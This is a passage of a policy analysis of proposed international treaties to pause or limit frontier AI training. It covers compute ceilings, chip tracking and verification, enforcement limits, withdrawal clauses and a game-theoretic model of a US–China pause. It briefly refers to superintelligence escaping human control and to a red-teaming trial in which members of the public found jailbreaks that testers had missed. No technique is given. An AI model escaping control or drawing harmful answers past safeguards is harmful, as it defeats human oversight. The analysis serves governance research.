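By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the ceiling, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep making it possible to produce more capable models with the same compute.

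Other proposals allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with three others from 2025: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a license or monitoring above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
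| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-V3 would have broken the first but none of the others.

### Chips and data centers

The draft by Scher and colleagues controls AI chips because inspectors cannot see a training run directly. It measures chips against the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

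The figure of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² total operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore train a small model without approval, but could hardly train a banned one.

Under the draft, owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. Large data centers would stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move into shared facilities that their owners could use remotely. Parties would have 120 days to register and move every cluster above the limit, but a timetable in an appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones.

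Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. This is practical because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and developers could then train it without approval.

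The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

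To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach to AI, and that intelligence agencies could easily miss them.

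### Who would decide

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an executive council, which could admit other members later. They start with these two countries because neither could achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

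Council members would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. They could also amend the treaty for every party without asking the others to ratify, whereas new caps under the Kyoto Protocol bound only the countries that accepted them. Taiwan poses a special problem because it makes most of the chips but is not a party to treaties such as the NPT. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules and admit inspectors without joining, as it does with the NPT.

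States outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips, other advanced chips or the equipment to make them. Parties could trade AI chips with one another if they gave 14 days' notice and the technical body approved the transfer, which it normally would. Access to chips would therefore be a reason to join, much as access to CFCs and refrigerators was under the Montreal Protocol. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries unless the parties stopped it.

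### Breaches and withdrawal

A party accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order more monitoring, require the party to give up chips or call for sanctions. It could also order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

The consensus rule would let the United States or China, the two most important parties, block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" without the council's approval. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers, mostly as a last resort after sanctions and similar measures. The council would review them afterwards, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Enforcement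 between the United States and China would therefore depend largely on the threat that one nuclear power might attack the other's data centers.

A party could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. Withdrawal would end its administrative duties but not the treaty's central prohibition, on building superintelligence. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it would face protective actions, as would a state that had never joined.

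### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and sketch one possible path. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or banks. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centers are and give notice of large training runs. Next they would test ways of checking how chips are used, and only then conclude the treaty.

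The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended a step of similar size, in which the United States would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026, a plan to slow AI development rather than halt it. The plan is written as a scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor calls the plan a temporary pause in frontier research, but Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries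 continue to scale up slowly.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarizes the terms of the deal from an interview with Kokotajlo. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other member could check what they were doing. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added under it. Each could do this with kill switches in the other's data centers. They could also build new data centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where attacking them would be less likely to start a war.

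These devices would reduce what a country could gain by joining, building up its computing power and then leaving. Scher and colleagues discuss similar devices but leave them out of their treaty because they prefer to keep deterrents to a minimum. A kill switch also creates a new risk that a rival could use it during an unrelated crisis.

The two plans would also be vulnerable to secret projects in different ways. Kokotajlo argues that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in data centers large enough to declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That argument is reasonable under a slowdown, because the open projects would keep advancing. Under a halt they would stop, so even a slow covert project could eventually overtake them.

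### Checking how chips are used

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways for two governments to check each other's compliance, assuming that a well-funded state was trying to cheat. They concluded that most of the methods would take years to develop, but that inspectors with enough access could often serve the same purpose.

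Inspectors can already visit a data center, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Interviews and whistleblower rewards are also available and have precedents in other treaties.

Another method would need only small changes to existing technology. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mainly send out text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only very slowly with the rest of the data center. The group could then run existing models but could not contribute much to a large training run.

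Other methods need more development:

- **Location checks.** A chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it exchanges signals with servers in known places. A state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the result.
- **Secure processors.** A small device attached to each chip could record what the chip was doing, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.
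- **Repeating the work.** The operator would record every job, and inspectors would run a sample again to see whether the results matched. They would need a data center that both governments trusted with their secrets, which would be very hard to provide.

Inspectors would use such methods to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a banned training run. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and about 280,000 are enough to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96 percent of the chips' time over a month. Because a cheater could spread the training out, they would have to account for about 99.7 percent over a year.

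Some activities would remain hard to detect. A state could divide a training run among many small data centers. Inspectors probably cannot tell from power use alone what a chip is doing if its owner is trying to hide it. Giving them more access would help, but it could also expose military secrets, a problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, even though these would be good places to cheat.

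What people do with a model after training it is also hard to monitor. Scher and colleagues put few limits on such uses because they judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research. That judgment may already be out of date. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. If existing models can do such research, limiting the training of new ones would not be enough.

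### When a control stops working

As dangerous models take less compute to train, more people can train them and inspectors have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, call the point at which a control no longer works its "enforcement breaking point". Suppose a dangerous model takes a month to train on 10,000 H100s. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, about 1,100 would be enough after two years and 370 after three, and a control that can find only sites with 10,000 H100s would no longer work.

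Enforcing a limit on computing power can be divided into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. The first two remain fairly workable as the limit falls, because inspectors can cut the power to a facility they know about and few factories can make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder, because a small data center looks like any other building.

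The table combines their findings with the training times and the timetable for finding clusters in the draft by Scher and colleagues:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Cooling equipment visible from above | Deadline for registering it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Units like those on hospitals and hotels | Day 10 |
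| 100 | 117 days | Little or nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-meter container | Day 100 |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. It missed every smaller one, but a cluster of about 1,000 H100s could break the limit in less than two weeks.

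Inspectors would have to find most small clusters through sales records, interviews and informants. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent in particular data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government worked hard to hide it.

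The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether detection is technically possible, not legal obstacles or how governments would respond to a breach.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because slower progress would give inspectors more time before they had to find smaller sites. But the treaty would then depend on a research ban, which is harder to check than the location of chips.

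### Relaxing or ending a limit

A compute limit would become costly if it outlasted the danger. Finke compares ways of deciding when to raise it, using four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition reflects the real danger, even if companies or opponents of AI try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has come true.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a government that changes its mind has a way out.
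- **Precedent:** whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are his ratings of seven options:

| How the limit could change | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
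| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in AI safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body would write | – | – | High | Medium |

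Only progress in safety scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it well. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a single method that drew harmful answers from an AI system in all ten test cases. When the developers invited the public to try, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limit too early.

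The medium score for an absence of incidents seems too high. As Finke notes, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and safe use of weaker systems is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

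This would give governments time to learn what they need to know, but it might let one party end the limit by rejecting both the conditions and an extension. New START expired in February 2026 after its only permitted extension, with no replacement ready. Finke suggests that agreement by a smaller group of parties could be enough if unanimity seems unlikely, but a government outside that group might refuse to join. Companies that expected the limit to expire could also spend its last years preparing to speed up development.

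### Where the four months come from

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal after extraordinary events. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The members need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data center takes twelve months, but builders have completed a smaller frontier facility in about four, so he uses the shorter time.

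By this calculation, a member would have little time to spare. If it noticed the construction a month after work began, the limit would still bind it for a month after the data center opened. But the outsider would also need time to train its model, and members might already have data centers they could use immediately.

Finke's assumption about the size of the data center is a more serious weakness. He assumes that the limit equals roughly what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run. But he also uses the treaty by Scher and colleagues as his general model, and its limit is far lower. An outsider with 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in 12 days, and might not have to build anything new. In that case, even four months' notice would be too long. Finke acknowledges that smaller facilities could shorten construction times, and that the calculation would change if members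 could track or block the outsider's chips.

Finke's short notice period would help members respond to an outsider, while the twelve months' notice in the treaty by Scher and colleagues would give members time to disarm a party that was leaving. A treaty could provide for both by letting the parties suspend the limit quickly if an outsider came close to overtaking them, while requiring long notice from a party that wanted to leave. The naval powers did something similar in 1936 with the escalator clause in their battleship treaty.

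Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty is a poor precedent for omitting the clause, because any party could end it with two years' notice, as Japan did.

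## Whether the major powers would join and keep an AI limit

An AI limit would fail if the United States or China refused to join or later left, even if inspectors could check compliance. In the older agreements, a few features of each problem strongly influenced whether states joined and stayed.

### How AI compares with ozone, climate and nuclear arms

| | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear arms | Frontier AI |
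| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essential states | Large users, then every possible producer | Dozens of emitters | Two, for the superpower limits | The United States and China, then the chip-making states |
| Gain from restraint | Large, even for the United States alone | Large together, small for a country acting alone | Lower costs and less risk for both rivals | Large if the danger is real, which experts dispute |
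| What a defector wins | Sales of a cheap gas | Cheaper energy and more industry | A military edge that a rival can usually offset | Possibly a decisive lead |
| Visibility of a breach | Measurable in the air, though it can take years | Shows up in energy and emissions data | Silos are easy to count, mobile missiles are not | Large data centers are visible, small ones and research are not |
| Few suppliers of a key input | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
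| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Years to decades | Months to years |

AI most resembles the ozone case in its supply chain. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and a few companies make what AI training depends on. Koopmanschap and Barten name TSMC, ASML and just three makers of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Governments that controlled these suppliers could withhold chips from countries outside an agreement, much as the ozone treaty's members withheld CFCs from non-members.

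Most other comparisons with ozone are discouraging. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement on the danger, available alternatives, and money and technology for developing countries. Experts disagree about the danger from AI. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans, while the rest thought it less likely. Also, no one sells a substitute that has the benefits of more capable AI without the risks.

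The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but if it alone paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Finke adds that ozone thinned slowly and steadily, whereas AI advances fast and exponentially. Governments could begin the ozone treaty with research alone, but he argues that an AI agreement should have binding limits from its first stage.

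The climate comparison fits the economics better, since AI, like fossil fuels, brings in money now while much of the harm would fall on others. However, an AI limit would need far fewer states at the start. Gan cites an older argument from political science that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. But a single defector could do much more damage than in a climate agreement. Other countries' emissions cuts still do some good when one country burns more coal, whereas their restraint on AI would have achieved almost nothing if one country built a superintelligence that escaped human control.

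Governments would also be tempted to free ride because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous. As in Barrett's model of an uncertain climate threshold, each government could tell itself that one more run adds only a little risk.

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for relations between the states in an AI agreement, because in both cases rivals fear that the other side will advance in secret. It also offers the most experience. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over 50 years of international monitoring and more than a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification. He finds only two other major arms agreements since the Second World War that required it. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses that states want to keep, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements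 on such technologies.

A country that capped its missiles gave up no profitable industry, as a country that limited AI might. A rival that secretly built a few more missiles still faced retaliation, but a state that secretly reached superintelligence might not. Leaders had also seen what nuclear weapons do. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and argues that such fears led states to accept the IAEA's inspectors. He assumes that governments negotiating an AI limit would be about as worried. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

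*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that where formal verification is too difficult, researchers look to the norms, openness and expert contacts that helped in the Cold War. Those measures suit rivals that have time to recover from a deception. Gan models how much time AI rivals would have.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan imagines a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly break the deal. The follower makes much of its progress by adopting the leader's methods. This benefit shrinks as the gap closes, so a cheating follower would need twelve months, not six, to overtake a leader that kept to the deal. The leader would have those twelve months to respond, minus any time it needs to restart its own program.

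Gan gives each outcome a value:

| | Follower pauses | Follower secretly advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader secretly advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

He assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control, the power that comes from leading in AI, is worth 4. The countries share control equally and get 2 each, unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

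Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, as in the lake example. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival in time restarts its own program, and both end up with 1.0. If p is the chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating does not pay when:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

So p must be at least 32 percent. Even then, a secret advance would succeed up to 68 percent of the time, and a government that thought a rival's success would be fatal would want much better odds.

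Detection also takes time. If inspectors would catch a cheater at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when m × w is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and pausing instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. The shortest window that gives inspectors a 32 percent chance is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

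The response window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even though nobody is using it to build stronger systems. A secret program that starts later has just as far to go, but it has more chips and gets there sooner:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the pause to each country, after monitoring costs |
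| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that both countries would rather race. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, which is the last point at which both would accept the deal. That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
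| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. The model stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, because after that point the pause would end before a secret program could catch up. This does not mean that cooperation fails at month 31.8.

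Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument, and he says the ones for survival and control are not based on evidence. He also treats even a temporary lead as a victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule. The model shows when cooperation is possible, but it does not show that countries would choose it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, because each country does best by advancing if it expects the other to advance.

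A greater danger does not always make a deal easier. In Gan's main scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even if a rival secretly advanced, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after several months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Barrett found the same weakness in environmental treaties whose members would lose by punishing a cheater.

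More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months. Cooperation could then never start unless monitoring became cheaper. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is close to the six-month gap in Gan's example. But Gan also assumes that the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's methods, a share he derived from his other assumptions. If China relies less on American methods, the two countries have less time to respond than in the example.

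Governments could slow the growth of computing power by limiting the supply of chips. Gan takes that growth as given, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose capping chip production.

### How much computing power grows during a notice period

If computing power doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/6) during n months' notice:

| Notice | Example | Growth in computing power |
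| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | ABM and INF treaties | 2 times |
| 12 months | Paris Agreement; draft by Scher and colleagues | 4 times |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 16 times |

AI systems would improve by smaller factors. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. The other members' stocks of chips would also grow, so a long notice period would not in itself give the leaving state an advantage. But all of them would resume the race at a faster pace than when they stopped.

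A notice requirement does more harm when a member needs to respond to a secret breach. If the member had to give notice before restarting, the notice period would count as delay in Gan's model. Under an extension of his calculation, cooperation would be possible only until about month 4 with four months' notice, and would be impossible from the start with twelve months' notice. A treaty would therefore have to let members suspend the limit as soon as they confirmed a breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention permits suspension after a material breach, but the accused state would probably deny the breach, as Russia did over the INF Treaty.

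### Chip controls and Montreal's trade ban

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview reported by The Straits Times that the best chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own.

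Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. IFP, the American think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop this. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. That many chips could reach the training ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose in about 16 days, so the rule would not be enough to enforce a limit that low.

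These controls resemble the ozone treaty's trade ban, but they give China no reason to join an AI limit. Countries could escape the trade ban by joining the treaty or showing that they complied with it. The chip controls are not tied to any agreement and are meant to preserve the American lead, so accepting a limit would not free China from them. They would give China a reason to join only if the United States offered to relax them in return.

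That offer would be hard for Washington to make. Bessent said in the same interview that keeping the lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The offer may also lose value over time, since the controls give China a reason to make its own chips. And China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need.

In Gan's model, holding back the follower has mixed effects. If hardware restrictions slowed the follower's research by 25 percent, the response window at the start of a pause would lengthen from 12 months to 13.5. But if the restrictions also led both countries to expect the leader to win 55 percent of strategic control in a race, rather than 50, the follower would gain less from the deal. Cooperation would then be possible only until month 10.8, or until month 2.9 if they expected the leader to win 60 percent.

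Once the United States and China had both joined, a chip ban against other countries would work more like Montreal's. The two would have their own reason to enforce it, because an outsider with enough chips could undo the pause. Leakage gave members of the ozone treaty a similar reason. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, a threat that resembles Montreal's ban on products containing CFCs. But the restrictions would punish those countries for helping China rather than for staying outside an agreement.

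Even this ban would need help from other governments. US senators have proposed forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). If China stayed out of an agreement and learned to make good chips, it could also sell them to other countries that refused to join.

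### What members could offer one another

Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members could also keep running their own AI chips under supervision. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The offer could appeal to most countries, since they have no frontier developers. They would give up little and could gain existing medical or scientific tools.

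Sharing computing power is risky because, unlike the refrigerants that the ozone fund helped pay for, it can also be used to break the agreement. Nuclear aid has the same problem. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It would be safer to let states use computing power in data centers that inspectors already monitor than to give them chips.

Paying China to join would be much harder. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. China's economy produces nearly $20 trillion a year, so one extra percentage point of growth would be worth nearly $200 billion in the first year. The ozone treaty's fund had a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. No plausible payment could replace gains of that size, so if China joined, it would be mainly because it feared the danger or expected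 to lose the race.

A payment could still make up for a smaller imbalance. In Gan's case where the leader expects 55 percent of control, suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 for complying. By his formulas, this would move the last month of cooperation from 10.8 back to 18.9, and both countries would still prefer the pause to a race. The payment is about an eighth of the leader's gain from the pause before monitoring costs. The leader could provide it as access to chips or help with safety research. Help with safety research would also make the leader safer, though some safety methods may help developers build stronger systems.

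Groups within each country would need compensation too. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop research on better AI chips, which would hurt TSMC, ASML and the governments that depend on their success. It would also leave many AI researchers without work. As a precedent for helping these researchers, Scher and colleagues cite a center that opened in 1994 to find peaceful jobs for Soviet nuclear scientists so they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

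### Trust after a change of American government

China would have reason to doubt that an American commitment would outlast the president who made it. The United States left the ABM Treaty and twice left the Paris Agreement after the White House changed parties. Chip policy changed in the same way when the November 2026 rule rescinded a Biden-era regulation on chip exports that the government published in January 2025 and never enforced. A later president could also withdraw a promise to sell China better chips.

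Finke expects members to keep an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, because he assumes other penalties would be minor. A good reputation is valuable to a state that expects to keep trading with others. But he is unsure whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with those without it. A government that expected to win the AI race might therefore care little about its reputation.

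An open withdrawal would be less dangerous than a secret breach, because the other side could restart too. China would mainly worry about who could restart faster. American companies have more advanced chips, so the United States would probably have the advantage if both countries resumed the race on the same day.

The length of a pause affects this risk. A 36-month pause that began early in a presidential term could end before the next inauguration, but the five-year pause in Plan A could not. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might last through several presidencies. Governments could agree on short pauses and renew them, but in Gan's model the response window would be shorter at each renewal. He does not work out what would happen over repeated renewals.

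American law offers little assurance that the United States would stay in an agreement, since presidents have left treaties that the Senate approved. Physical restrictions on computing hardware might offer more. For example, if inspectors had slowed the connections between chips to prevent large training runs, a president who left the agreement would have to restore those connections before such runs could start, and Chinese inspectors still on site could see that work begin.
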